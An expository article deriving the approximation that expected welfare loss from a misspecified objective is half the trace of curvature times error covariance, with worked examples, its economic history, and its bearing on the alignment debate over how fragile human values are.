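# Expected Welfare Loss as the Trace of Curvature Times Specification-Error Covariance

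## What the formula measures and the terms it uses

When a person writes down an objective slightly wrong and an optimiser then acts on it, the outcome falls short of the best one available. The expected welfare loss is the average size of that shortfall over the errors the writer might have made. Near a smooth maximum it is approximately

expected loss ≈ ½ tr(HΣ)

where the matrix H records how sharply welfare falls away from its peak in each direction, and the matrix Σ records how large the misses tend to be and how they go together. Economists have worked with versions of this result since the 1950s, mostly in production planning and economic policy. More recently it has surfaced in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, where it bears on how accurate a written objective needs to be.

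An office building can illustrate the terms. A facilities manager writes down a target temperature and humidity, and a control system brings the building to those targets. An outcome x is a list of d numbers, here the temperature and humidity. The welfare function W(x) is the true value of that outcome, in this case how comfortable the people in the building are, regardless of what the manager wrote. W is highest at x*, say 21 degrees and 45 per cent humidity. If the manager instead writes 22 degrees and 45 per cent, the specification error is the gap between the written objective and the true one. The control system meets the written targets exactly, so the displacement e, the gap between the chosen outcome and x*, is one degree in temperature and zero in humidity. The welfare loss is W(x*) minus the welfare at 22 degrees and 45 per cent humidity.

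Specification error is a mistake in the objective, while displacement is the resulting shift in the outcome. The two coincide here only because the manager made a target error, a mistake about where the best outcome lies. If the manager had instead overstated the marginal value of an extra degree, that would have been a weight error, and one could not read the displacement directly from the sheet.

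### Why a small error costs little

Take temperature alone. The gradient of W is then just its slope: if one more degree would add 0.3 units of comfort, the gradient is 0.3. At x* the slope has to be zero. If it were positive, a slightly warmer building would be better, and if it were negative, a slightly cooler one would be, and in either case x* would not be the maximum. What remains is the curvature h, which is minus the second derivative of W at x* and measures how quickly the slope changes as one moves away. For a small displacement e,

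W(x* + e) ≈ W(x*) + 0 · e − ½he²

so the loss is about ½he².

With h = 1, an error of 0.1 reduces welfare by 0.005 and an error of 0.2 reduces it by 0.02, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. If the slope were 1 instead of zero, an error of 0.1 in the wrong direction would reduce welfare by about 0.1, twenty times the 0.005 loss.

The argument requires the welfare function to be smooth at its maximum and the maximum to be interior, meaning that the optimiser could move a little either way from it. On a very hot day, the cooling plant may be unable to cool the building below 23 degrees. The best attainable temperature is then 23, but people would still prefer it cooler, so the slope of the welfare function there is not zero. A setting slightly above 23 reduces comfort in proportion to the error. The argument fails in the same way if the welfare function has a sharp point at its peak.

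The formula treats the error e as random because anyone who knew it in advance would correct it. If the errors average zero, the mean of e² is their variance σ², and the expected loss is ½hσ². When h = 1, errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 cause an average loss of 0.005. A manager who also habitually sets the building 0.1 too warm loses a further 0.005. The variance doesn't include this extra loss, so the plain formula assumes errors with mean zero.

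### From one dimension to several

With several dimensions, the gradient is a list of slopes, one for each dimension. If another unit of warmth would add 0.2 to comfort and another unit of humidity would add 0.1, the gradient is (0.2, 0.1). At x*, it is (0, 0). The Hessian is the square table of second derivatives. Its diagonal entries give the curvature in each dimension alone, and its off-diagonal entries show how a change in one dimension alters the slope in another. Because W curves downward at its maximum, the curvature matrix H is defined for convenience as minus the Hessian of W at x*.

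Suppose that, in suitable units, H for the office has 2 in both diagonal entries and 1 in both off-diagonal entries. The positive off-diagonal entries mean that excess warmth makes excess humidity worse. The loss from a displacement e is ½eᵀHe, which here equals e₁² + e₁e₂ + e₂². A building that is 0.1 too warm and 0.1 too damp has a loss of 0.03. One that is 0.1 too warm and 0.1 too dry has a loss of only 0.01, although both displacements are the same size.

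Eigenvalues measure this difference. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it stretches. The office's H has an eigenvalue of 3 in the direction "warmer and damper together" and an eigenvalue of 1 in the direction "warmer and drier". The larger the eigenvalue, the steeper the direction, and at a maximum no eigenvalue of H is negative. *What is the Hessian*, an explainer for people who train machine-learning models, likewise says that eigenvalues describe how steeply a function rises from its minimum and that eigenvectors identify the combinations of parameters that matter most. The function there is a training loss, which engineers minimise, so its Hessian needs no change of sign.

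The formula also uses the covariance matrix of the displacement, Σ. Its diagonal entries are the variances in each dimension, and its off-diagonal entries are covariances, which are positive when two errors tend to have the same sign. If the manager's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 in each dimension, the diagonal entries are 0.01. If one badly calibrated instrument tends to push both targets up or both down, the covariance might be 0.005.

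The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. The trace of H is 2 + 2 = 4, and its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. For the office, the trace of HΣ is 0.05, and the expected loss is half of that, 0.025. The expected loss would be 0.02 if the errors were uncorrelated and 0.015 if their covariance were −0.005. The manager is equally inaccurate about each dimension in all three cases, but the highest expected loss is two thirds larger than the lowest.

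The formula multiplies the curvature along each eigenvector of H by the variance of the displacement in that direction, adds up the products, and halves the total. For the correlated errors above, the products are 3 × 0.015 and 1 × 0.005, which again sum to 0.05. Some authors absorb the ½ into H, so two published versions may differ by a factor of two only because their conventions differ.

The loss also depends on how many dimensions people specify and how sensitive welfare is to each. An office manager who adds targets for lighting, noise and air flow could get each one wrong, but the occupants may hardly notice some of them. The effective rank of H, its trace divided by its largest eigenvalue, measures how widely this sensitivity is spread across directions. It equals d when the curvature is the same in every direction. For the office it is 4/3, out of a maximum of 2. A low effective rank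 can keep the loss bounded as dimensions are added, but only under conditions on the scale of H and on the errors.

### Origins in economics

The algebra comes from work on planning under uncertainty. Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil (1957) studied decision-makers with a quadratic criterion, one that penalises the square of a miss, who have to act before they know everything relevant. In the simplest case the planner picks an action a, the ideal action z is still unknown, and the payoff is −½h(a − z)². Averaging over z gives

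−½h(a − mean of z)² − ½h · (variance of z)

The action a appears only in the first term, so the planner should set a equal to the mean of z, as if the forecast were certain. Economists call this certainty equivalence. The second term is the expected loss from not knowing z, and no choice of a reduces it. This term is the expected loss formula in one dimension.

Bricker's lecture notes on operations research give the general version, in which the best decision depends only on the expected value of the unknown quantity and is a linear function of the current state. They then describe a factory model that Simon built with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth, in which a manager chooses production and work force size in each period, given the inventory and the previous period's work force. Theil and a co-author later studied the second term, the welfare loss from forecasting errors,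 for an imagined American policy-maker trying to end the depression between 1933 and 1936.

In that literature, the planner has the correct objective but a wrong forecast. The same mathematics applies when the forecast is correct and the objective is misspecified, because the loss depends only on how far the outcome lands from x*.

Quadratic criteria are popular largely because their algebra is easy, which is a reason to use them with some care. Judy Klein, in a history that covers Simon's and Muth's work at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, describes a "modeling-strategy turn" in control engineering in the 1960s and in macroeconomics in the 1970s. Researchers in both fields came to focus more on the properties of their mathematical models and less on the things they were modelling.

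George Akerlof and Janet Yellen (1985) made economists in general familiar with how small such losses are. Someone who optimises slightly wrongly incurs a second-order loss, meaning one proportional to the square of the mistake. By 2014 the point was well enough known that Gabaix put it in a footnote to *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, as a consequence of the envelope theorem. That theorem rests on the zero slope described above: at an optimum, a small change in one's choice has no first-order effect on the value obtained.

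In Gabaix's own model, individually small mistakes can add up to a large loss. A person chooses a single number, and the ideal choice is a weighted sum of perhaps 10,000 factors, among them changes in the person's wealth, interest rates, demographic trends in China and discoveries of copper. The loss is half the squared error in the choice, so h = 1. A sensible person ignores most of the factors. Ignoring one that would have moved the choice by 0.1 causes a loss of 0.005, as before. Ignoring a hundred of that size causes an average loss of 0.5 if they are unrelated and equally likely to push up or down. If all hundred push the same way, the choice is off by 10 and the loss is 50. The individual mistakes are the same size in both cases, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from how they combine. In several dimensions, the covariance matrix Σ has to capture this.

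Gabaix also objects that Akerlof and Yellen's near-rational approach bounds people's losses without specifying precisely which actions they take. The trace formula instead takes the distribution of actions as given and calculates the loss from it, so its result is only as accurate as one's knowledge of that distribution.

### The question of fragile values

The alignment literature came to the same problem through an argument about human values. Katja Grace (2019), in *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, summarises the traditional version, which holds that it is hard to describe the future people want, and that most futures fitting even a slightly wrong description will be worthless. Grace was not convinced by the second claim. The usual illustrations leave out an entire ingredient, such as boredom or consciousness, and so arrive at a universe that is endlessly repetitive or has no experience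 in it. Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine-learning system that has learned faces from examples will also be imperfect, but most of its faces will look like faces. Grace thought it mattered even more whether an AI would take over suddenly or people could keep correcting it, and regarded these as "empirical questions about the scales of different effects".

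The formula covers only part of this disagreement, the case where an objective includes the right things but gets each of them slightly wrong. It does not cover an objective with no term for humidity, since the optimiser may then put humidity anywhere, and the displacement need not be small. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short note by the research group Dovetail, gives a more extreme example. Putting a minus sign in front of a correct objective is a tiny edit to the text, but optimising the result produces the worst possible outcome. Dovetail accepts that small changes usually have small effects, as they do when one can represent values by something like a convex loss function. It also expects that a non-trivial fraction of the approximate objectives an AI system might really end up with would be catastrophic under strong optimisation, and that a non-trivial fraction would turn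 out well. Dovetail states this as a belief and leaves the mathematics for future work.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had replied to Grace that the trouble starts with the word "distance", because two descriptions of what is good may be close by one measure and far apart by another, and nobody knows which measure is relevant. About a year later, in a forum exchange over a review of Grace's post, Wentworth sketched a way to make the question precise by expanding the utility function to second order around its best world-state and examining the eigenvalues of the Hessian there. If constraints confine the reachable states to directions with eigenvalues near zero, every reachable state near the best one is almost as good. But value is fragile to any error that shifts the optimum along directions with large eigenvalues, if the constraints allow movement in those directions.

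Wentworth's toy model includes the curvature matrix H from the trace formula but not the error covariance Σ. It identifies the directions in which errors would cause large losses, but not how likely those errors are. H could also supply the missing measure of distance, since eᵀHe is larger for a step in a steep direction than for an equal step in a flat one. Wentworth warned that the model has a very long list of problems and claimed only that it conveys roughly what kind of things are involved. Two of the problems follow from the definitions. The expansion holds only near x*, and a powerful optimiser with a faulty objective may end up far from it. Someone also has to choose which numbers describe an outcome before the Hessian can be computed.

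## Deriving the expected loss

The argument for one dimension carries over to any number of them. Write the chosen outcome as x* + e. If W has two derivatives at x*, Taylor's theorem gives

W(x* + e) = W(x*) + gᵀe − ½eᵀHe + remainder

where g is the gradient at x* and the remainder shrinks faster than the squared length of e. At an interior maximum g is zero, for the same reason as in one dimension. Subtracting the result from W(x*) leaves

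loss = W(x*) − W(x* + e) ≈ ½eᵀHe

*Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation* (Plummer, 2026) uses the same expansion for "regret", the usual name for welfare loss in statistics. Plummer also assumes that no outcome far from the best one is nearly as good. Without that assumption, a small loss would not imply a small displacement.

W must be the function that x* maximises, because otherwise the expansion can have a first-order term. A lemma in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows this for a prediction model fitted to minimise a combined error over several groups of people. When the fitted parameters differ slightly from the best ones, the combined error rises by half a quadratic form plus a third-order remainder. The error for any single group also has a term proportional to the difference, because the parameters that minimise the combined error need not be the best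 ones for that group. A small difference can therefore noticeably help one group and hurt another while hardly changing the combined error.

### When a constraint binds

Constraints can also make the gradient nonzero at the optimum. In *Experimental Design for Policy Choice*, Higbee (2026) considers a policy-maker who sets a policy, such as a subsidy for school attendance, within a budget and other limits. Higbee uses the same definition of H but keeps the first-order term in the approximation, since the gradient at the best permitted policy is not generally zero.

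The leftover slope adds to the expected loss when a limit binds, because the outcome can then move only to the worse side. The plant that could not cool the office below 23 degrees may leave it at 23.2 but never at 22.8. The displacement therefore has a positive mean, so the first-order term gᵀe does not average to zero the way it would if the errors had mean zero.

A constraint that always holds with equality is easier to handle. Someone who must spend exactly a given sum can only trade one item against another, and at the constrained optimum the slope of utility along those trades is zero, so the formula applies to displacements along the budget line. If the constraint is curved, its curvature also matters. Gabaix accounts for this by adding the constraint, multiplied by its Lagrange multiplier, to the utility function before taking second derivatives.

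Aldridge (2026), in *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance*, finds the same division in investment portfolios. With a quadratic penalty for risk and a fixed budget, the expected loss is exactly half a trace. This result fails under a ban on short selling, which stops investors from holding negative amounts of an asset, because some holdings stay at zero and do not change smoothly with the input figures.

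### Taking the average

Suppose a school kitchen orders rice and potatoes for the month, in tonnes. The supplier delivers exactly what the cook writes down, so the displacement is simply the error in the order. A tonne of rice feeds more children than a tonne of potatoes, and misjudging it costs more. Let the curvature matrix be

H = [[4, 1], [1, 1]]

where the inner brackets are the rows. If the cook orders 0.1 tonnes too much rice and 0.2 tonnes too much of potatoes, then eᵀHe = 4(0.1)² + 2(0.1)(0.2) + (0.2)² = 0.12, and the loss is 0.06.

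To average over possible errors, one has to separate H, which is fixed, from e, which varies. Written out in full, eᵀHe is the sum of H_ij e_i e_j over all pairs i and j. The products e_i e_j are the entries of a d-by-d matrix, eeᵀ. Multiplying H by that matrix gives a new matrix whose i-th diagonal entry is the sum of H_ij e_j e_i over j. Adding up the diagonal entries therefore gives back the same total:

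eᵀHe = tr(Heeᵀ)

For the kitchen, eeᵀ is [[0.01, 0.02], [0.02, 0.04]]. The diagonal entries of Heeᵀ are both 0.06, and their sum is 0.12 again.

A trace is only a sum, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the expectation can move inside:

E[½eᵀHe] = ½ tr(H E[eeᵀ])

If the errors have mean b and covariance Σ, then E[eeᵀ] = Σ + bbᵀ. This is the several-dimensional version of the rule that a mean square equals the variance plus the square of the mean. Substituting it gives

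expected loss ≈ ½ tr(HΣ) + ½bᵀHb

and when b is zero only the trace remains. If the analyst is unsure about H itself, the mean of H can take its place, provided that the uncertainty about H has nothing to do with the errors.

The calculation uses only the mean and covariance of the errors. The errors need not be normal, but their second moments must be finite for Σ to exist. In one dimension with h = 1, an error that is always plus or minus 0.1 has variance 0.01 and an expected loss of 0.005. So does an error that is zero 99 times in 100 and plus or minus 1 the remaining time. But the first error causes a loss of 0.005 every time, while the second usually causes none and occasionally causes a loss of 0.5. The trace is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough for someone who minds rare large losses more than frequent small ones.

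If W is quadratic, the remainder is zero and the formula is exact for errors of any size. Aldridge checked this case with heavy-tailed, skewed, discrete and many-peaked distributions of costs, and the shape made no difference.

For other welfare functions, the formula can be inaccurate even when the variance is finite. Suppose an error is usually 0.1 but one time in a thousand is 10. With h = 1 the formula gives about 0.055, and nine tenths of that comes from the rare case, where the expansion around x* may approximate actual welfare poorly. Yang and Yuan (2026), in *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation*, prove that a similar problem can arise when a decision-maker estimates the coefficients of a linear objective from n observations and then optimises. In smooth cases, half a trace governs the expected loss, as usual. But when the loss grows with the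 fourth power of the error and extreme observations are fairly common, rare events can dominate the average. In their worst case, the expected loss shrinks like 1/n with the plain sample mean, but like 1/n² if extreme observations are trimmed first. The size of the neglected terms in practice has to be checked separately.

### The factor of one half

The loss includes a factor of ½ because the slope steepens in proportion to distance from the peak. At distance t from the peak, welfare falls at rate ht. Over a displacement e, this rate rises linearly from zero to he, so it averages ½he, and multiplying by e gives a loss of ½he².

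Aldridge derives the same factor of one half without assuming a smooth peak. A planner acts on average costs before learning the actual ones. The planner's expected loss is at most the negative of the covariance between the actual costs and the decisions that would have been best. If the best decision responds linearly to costs, the loss is exactly half this bound, because a response that grows steadily from zero averages half its final size. If the average cost lies on the boundary between two options, the smallest change in cost flips the decision, and the loss can approach the full bound.

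Theil (1960), in *Forecasting in Its Relation to Government Policy-Making*, includes the ½ in the matrix. He writes the "loss of welfare" as a quadratic form with matrix −½K, where K is the Hessian of welfare, so −½K is ½H in the present notation. Another common choice is to start from the squared error (a − z)², whose second derivative is 2, which cancels the ½. Plummer accordingly has a factor of 2 in the curvature matrix for a squared loss. Either convention is fine, but taking the matrix from one source and the formula from another makes the answer wrong by a factor of two.

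A factor of two can also come from a real mistake. Suppose a planner minimises a cost cz plus a quadratic term ½z², where c is uncertain with variance 0.01. Learning c in advance lets the planner reduce the first term by 0.01 on average, but this raises the second by 0.005, so knowing c is worth 0.005. Aldridge points out that leaving the quadratic term out of the evaluation doubles the reported loss, and changing the convention does not correct this error.

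### Errors that do not average out

In the kitchen example, suppose the cook's errors are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.1 tonnes for rice and 0.2 tonnes for potatoes. Then tr(HΣ) = 4(0.01) + 1(0.04) = 0.08, and the expected loss is half that, 0.04. If the cook also orders 0.1 tonnes too much rice on average, the bias term adds ½ × 4 × (0.1)² = 0.02.

The two terms respond very differently to a second opinion. Suppose n cooks with independent errors each write an order and the kitchen uses the average. The covariance falls to Σ/n, but the bias stays where it was:

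expected loss ≈ (1/n) ½ tr(HΣ) + ½bᵀHb

The loss is 0.06 with one cook, 0.024 with ten and 0.0204 with a hundred. Adding more cooks reduces it very little further, because the remaining 0.02 comes from an error they share. The same is true of any other shared source of error, such as an out-of-date list of pupils, even if it pushes the order up in some months and down in others. Such errors are part of the covariance when we average over months, but asking more cooks in any one month does not reduce them.

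Theil took an example from the forecasts the Dutch Central Planning Bureau made for 23 economic variables between 1949 and 1955, excluding 1952. The predicted changes were on average 70 per cent of the actual ones. Theil compared the loss from a forecast with the loss from assuming that nothing would change, a ratio in which the factor of ½ cancels. If every prediction had fallen short by exactly 30 per cent, the ratio would have been 0.3² = 0.09, whatever the policy-maker's preferences. Averaging many forecasts with that same shortfall would not have reduced the ratio.

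Theil thought this figure too favourable, because the real shortfalls were not proportionate. Errors that scatter around the shortfall add further loss. When the predictable part of a change is small enough, the scatter can add more loss than the forecast removes. The policy-maker then does better to ignore the forecast and assume no change, accepting a bias to remove the variance.

### Errors in related dimensions

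For two dimensions the trace is

tr(HΣ) = H₁₁σ₁² + H₂₂σ₂² + 2H₁₂σ₁₂

where σ₁₂ is the covariance of the two errors. If H is diagonal, H₁₂ is zero and the last term disappears. The errors may then be as strongly correlated as they like without changing the expected loss. The same is true in d dimensions, where each off-diagonal entry of Σ meets only the matching entry of H.

Rice and potatoes are substitutes, so more of one lowers the marginal value of the other. Since H is the negative of the Hessian, its off-diagonal entry is positive for substitutes. A cook who orders too much of both wastes a lot of food, while one who orders too much rice and too few potatoes can still feed everyone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, their covariance is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, which raises the trace from 0.08 to 0.10 and the expected loss from 0.04 to 0.05. At a correlation of −0.5, the expected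 loss is 0.03. In general, the expected loss is 0.04 + 0.02ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so it ranges from 0.02 to 0.06.

The signs reverse for complements, such as cups and saucers, where more of one raises the marginal value of the other. Ordering too many of both is then less harmful than ordering too many of one and too few of the other.

When the loss matrix has off-diagonal terms, correcting a specification one line at a time can raise the loss. Theil gives an example with 1 on the diagonal, −0.9 off it, and two forecasts that are both too high by 1. Leaving out the ½, the loss is 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2. Fully correcting the second forecast alone raises the loss to 1. The best change to that forecast reduces its error only from 1 to 0.9, which lowers the loss to 0.19. Theil saw no reason to expect a diagonal matrix in practice.

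Whether correcting only one error helps depends on Σ as well as H, because it depends on how the two errors are correlated. Hold H fixed and suppose each error is plus or minus 1 with equal probability. If the errors always have the same sign, the average loss is 0.2, and correcting the second error raises it to 1, as in Theil's case. If the signs are independent, the average loss is 2, and the same correction halves it.

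Gabaix's model has such cross terms even though the person in it makes only one choice. The leading term of the loss is half a double sum over pairs of neglected factors. Each pair contributes the covariance of the two factors, multiplied by the effect of each on the ideal choice and by the curvature. Because all the factors move the same choice, nearly every pair has a cross term. Gabaix lets the person use a simplified covariance in which most correlations are zero. This would not change the calculated loss if the matrix were diagonal, but here it can leave out nearly all of the loss, as it would with the hundred factors that all pushed the same way.

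### Changing the units

The kitchen could just as well order potatoes by the two-tonne lorryload. Every error in potatoes is then half as large numerically, and the curvature has to rise to compensate, because a miss of one lorryload is a miss of two tonnes. More generally, let A be any invertible matrix that converts old units into new ones, so that the new displacement is Ae. The covariance becomes AΣAᵀ. The loss from a given error cannot depend on how one records it, which means that the new curvature matrix must be A⁻ᵀHA⁻¹, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. Then

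tr(A⁻ᵀHA⁻¹ · AΣAᵀ) = tr(A⁻ᵀHΣAᵀ) = tr(HΣ)

The first step cancels A⁻¹A. The second moves Aᵀ from the end of the product to the front, which does not change the trace, and cancels it with A⁻ᵀ. The same cancellations leave the bias term unchanged.

The eigenvalues of H have no such protection. With uncorrelated errors, three ways of recording the potatoes give:

| Unit for potatoes | H | Eigenvalues of H | Effective rank of H | tr(HΣ) |
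|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-tonne lorryload | [[4, 2], [2, 4]] | 6 and 2 | 1.33 | 0.08 |
| Tonne | [[4, 1], [1, 1]] | 4.30 and 0.70 | 1.16 | 0.08 |
| Hundred kilograms | [[4, 0.1], [0.1, 0.01]] | 4.00 and 0.0075 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

With potatoes measured in hundreds of kilograms, the problem seems to have one steep direction and one almost flat one. Potatoes still account for half of the expected loss, because the standard deviation of their error is now 2 instead of 0.2. The eigenvalues of H are therefore not very informative until someone has fixed the units, for instance by choosing them so that a typical error is the same size in every dimension.

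The change of units turns HΣ into A⁻ᵀHΣAᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues. Plummer similarly ranks directions by their curvature relative to a second matrix, which measures how much information it takes to move the decision. Both matrices change together with the units, so the ranking does not depend on the units.

The expected loss still depends on the units of welfare. Doubling W doubles both H and the loss. More generally, replacing W with any smooth function of W that has a positive slope multiplies H by a positive constant, because the gradient of W is zero at x*. To leading order, all small losses then change by the same factor, so a comparison between two ways of writing the objective gives the same result.

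## Deciding where the error enters the objective

The covariance matrix Σ describes errors in the outcome, but people usually know more about the mistakes they make when writing the objective. Suppose a town council runs a bus service and a library. It could set the weekly hours of each, or it could tell its officers how much an extra hour of each is worth to residents and let them weigh that against the cost. A mistake in the hours is a target error, which carries over directly to the outcome. A mistake in the value of an hour is a weight error, and its effect on the outcome depends on how quickly costs rise.

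Economists took an early interest in where the error enters the objective. In *The Quality of Quantitative Economic Policy-making*, Zellner (1974) considered policy-makers who mis-specify their targets and their costs of change.

### What a weight error does to the outcome

Suppose each extra hour of bus service costs much more than the last, because the council soon has to pay drivers overtime, while the cost of an extra library hour rises slowly. The officers extend each service until another hour costs as much as the council says it is worth. If the council overstates the value of an hour by the same amount for both services, the officers add only a few extra bus hours but many extra library hours.

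At a displacement e from x*, the slope of true welfare is −He. If the written objective overstates the slopes by g and is otherwise correct, its slope is g − He. The optimiser stops where this is zero:

He = g, so e = H⁻¹g

The inverse matrix H⁻¹ has the same eigenvectors as H, but each eigenvalue is replaced by its reciprocal. The loss is therefore

½eᵀHe = ½gᵀH⁻¹HH⁻¹g = ½gᵀH⁻¹g

If the weight errors have mean zero and covariance Σ_g, the displacement has covariance Σ = H⁻¹Σ_gH⁻¹. Substituting this into the trace formula gives

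expected loss ≈ ½ tr(HΣ) = ½ tr(H⁻¹Σ_g)

In one dimension the loss is g²/2h. Curvature divides the squared displacement by h² but multiplies the loss from any given displacement by h. The first effect is stronger, so weight errors do less harm in directions of higher curvature.

For example, suppose H = diag(100, 1), with buses as the steep dimension and the library as the flat one. Suppose also that the errors are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.1.

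| | Buses (curvature 100) | Library (curvature 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement from a typical target error | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Expected loss from target errors | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.505 |
| Displacement from a typical weight error | 0.001 | 0.1 | |
| Expected loss from weight errors | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.00505 |

Buses account for 99 per cent of the loss from target errors, and the library accounts for 99 per cent of the loss from weight errors. A council that sets the hours itself should therefore check its figure for buses, while one that states values should check its figure for the library, even though residents and costs are the same in both cases.

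The two standard deviations of 0.1 are not comparable, because the council measures target errors in hours and weight errors in value per hour. The totals therefore don't show that stating values is a hundred times safer than fixing hours. A weight error of 10 for buses would displace the outcome by 0.1 and lose 0.5, the same as a target error of 0.1. The choice between the two methods also depends on how accurately the council can judge hours and values.

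In very flat directions, a weight error loses far more than a target error of the same size. If the library's curvature were 0.01, a target error of 0.1 would lose only 0.00005. A weight error of 0.1 would displace the outcome by 10 and lose 0.5, assuming the quadratic approximation still held that far from x*. If the curvature were zero, H would have no inverse, and the officers would keep adding hours until they reached a limit.

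Correlations between errors can also work the other way round. The school kitchen had H = [[4, 1], [1, 1]], and ordering too much of both foods was worse than ordering too much of one and too little of the other. Now suppose the cook states the value of a tonne of each food and a supplier chooses the quantities. The relevant matrix is

H⁻¹ = ⅓ [[1, −1], [−1, 4]]

If each weight error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected loss is 0.0083 when the errors are uncorrelated, 0.0067 when their correlation is 0.5, and 0.01 when it is −0.5. A cook who overvalues both foods causes relatively little loss, because more rice makes extra potatoes less useful, which limits the increase in the order. If the cook overvalues one food and undervalues the other, the supplier replaces a lot of the undervalued food with the overvalued one.

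### Errors in other parameters

Many objectives contain numbers that are neither targets nor weights, such as a population forecast or the price of fuel. Call these parameters θ, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the optimum with respect to them, known as the Jacobian. Each entry of J is the change in one dimension of the best outcome per unit change in one parameter. A small error δ in θ then displaces the outcome by about Jδ. If δ has mean zero and covariance Σ_θ, the displacement has covariance JΣ_θJᵀ, and

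expected loss ≈ ½ tr(JᵀHJΣ_θ)

One way to find J is to change each parameter slightly, solve the problem again and measure how far the optimum moves. Another is to differentiate the condition that every slope is zero at the optimum. This gives J = H⁻¹B, where B records how each slope changes with each parameter. For a target, J is the identity matrix, because the optimum moves one for one with the target. For a weight, B is the identity matrix, so J is H⁻¹.

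Suppose the council's officers use a population forecast, and each extra thousand residents raises the value of a bus hour by 2 and of a library hour by 1. Then J has entries 0.02 and 1, and JᵀHJ = 100(0.02)² + 1² = 1.04. A forecast error with a standard deviation of 100 residents causes an expected loss of 0.0052. Almost all of this loss comes from the library, even though the forecast affects the value of a bus hour twice as much as that of a library hour.

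This rule assumes that the objective would lead to x* if the parameters were right. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where it would not. In the paper's setting, a firm fits a family of probability distributions to data and then makes the decision, such as how much stock to order, that would be best under the fitted distribution. If no distribution in the family leads to the best decision, some loss remains however much data the firm collects.

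The loss also depends on how the firm fits the parameters. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable, which may not lead to the best decision available within the family. The loss can then have a nonzero slope at the fitted parameters. This adds a first-order term that shrinks like 1/√n with n observations, more slowly than the quadratic term, which shrinks like 1/n. Elmachtoub and colleagues show that choosing parameters to minimise the cost of the resulting decisions removes this first-order term. But when the family contains the true distribution, maximum likelihood does better because its quadratic term is smaller.

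### Errors in the curvature

Suppose the council sets target hours t and a penalty for missing them, −½(x − t)ᵀĤ(x − t), where Ĥ is its estimate of H. This objective has its maximum at t as long as every eigenvalue of Ĥ is positive. If the officers can reach t, the displacement therefore equals the error in t, regardless of Ĥ, and an error in Ĥ causes no welfare loss when t is right.

An error in curvature matters once something else moves the outcome away from the target. If the true curvature is H, the estimate is Ĥ and the weight error is g, the displacement is Ĥ⁻¹g and the loss is ½gᵀĤ⁻¹HĤ⁻¹g. In one dimension with h = 1 and g = 0.1, the loss is 0.005 when the curvature is estimated correctly. An estimate of 0.5 doubles the displacement and raises the loss to 0.02, while an estimate of 2 halves the displacement and lowers the loss to 0.00125. In this case, the same weight error causes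 a larger loss the more the curvature is underestimated.

A binding budget has a larger effect. Suppose both targets are right, but the council can afford one unit less than the two targets combined. With H = diag(100, 1), the officers should take about 0.01 from buses and 0.99 from the library, for a loss of 0.495 compared with meeting both targets. If the council wrote the same curvature for both services, the officers split the shortfall equally and the loss is 12.6. The council made no mistake about targets or marginal values, so the extra loss of about 12.1 comes entirely from the wrong curvature.

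In a sum of squared misses, people often call the factor in front of each square its "weight", but an error in that factor is an error in curvature. The effect of such an error depends on the form of the objective. If the council writes a value per hour minus a quadratic cost, wᵀx − ½xᵀĤx, the optimum is Ĥ⁻¹w. A wrong Ĥ then moves the outcome even if w is exactly right, because the objective has no separate target that fixes the optimum.

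### Uncertain costs and fixed budgets

Aldridge derives the inverse-curvature formula for quadratic programs, in which a planner minimises

cᵀz + (λ/2)zᵀQz

The planner chooses z before learning the costs c, which have covariance Σ. The matrix Q gives the shape of the quadratic penalty and λ its strength, so the curvature matrix H is λQ. If there are no constraints, the expected loss is exactly

tr(Q⁻¹Σ)/(2λ)

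Doubling λ halves the loss, because a planner with a stronger penalty responds less to the cost estimates. In a portfolio, λ would be the investor's aversion to risk.

Equality constraints rule out some displacements. If the planner has to satisfy Az = b, as with a fixed total budget, the loss becomes −½ tr(MΣ) with a corrected matrix M. In terms of H,

−M = H⁻¹ − H⁻¹Aᵀ(AH⁻¹Aᵀ)⁻¹AH⁻¹

The subtracted part removes the movements that would break the constraint. If the council's total hours are fixed, for example, the officers can lengthen the library's week only by cutting buses. The curvature along that trade is 100 + 1 = 101, and −M is [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]/101. With the same weight errors as before, the expected loss falls from 0.00505 to about 0.0001. Overstating both values by the same amount now causes no loss, because only the difference between them affects the choice.

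Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, use this matrix to train forecasting models. Their objective has a known curved part and a linear part that the model predicts. They multiply each forecast error by −M before using it to correct the model. This amplifies errors in flat directions, suppresses those in steep ones and discards those that cannot change the decision. In most of their tests, the method led to better decisions than competing methods. The derivation requires the set of binding constraints to stay the same when the forecast changes slightly.

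Aldridge simulated a ban on short selling, under which that set can change. The loss was between 55 and 71 per cent of the covariance between costs and best decisions, depending on the distribution of costs, instead of exactly half.

Weight errors also affect a plan's predicted welfare. *Second Order Risk* (2009), a finance paper, describes a tendency for the modelled utility of the apparent best choice to exceed what even perfect information could achieve. It also attributes an average loss to the displacement. When weight errors have mean zero, the chosen plan's predicted welfare exceeds the true maximum by ½ tr(H⁻¹Σ_g) on average, and its actual welfare falls short of the true maximum by the same amount. The average gap between predicted and actual welfare is therefore twice the expected welfare loss. A pure target error shifts the peak without raising it, so predicted welfare equals the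 true maximum.

### When the objective has no curvature

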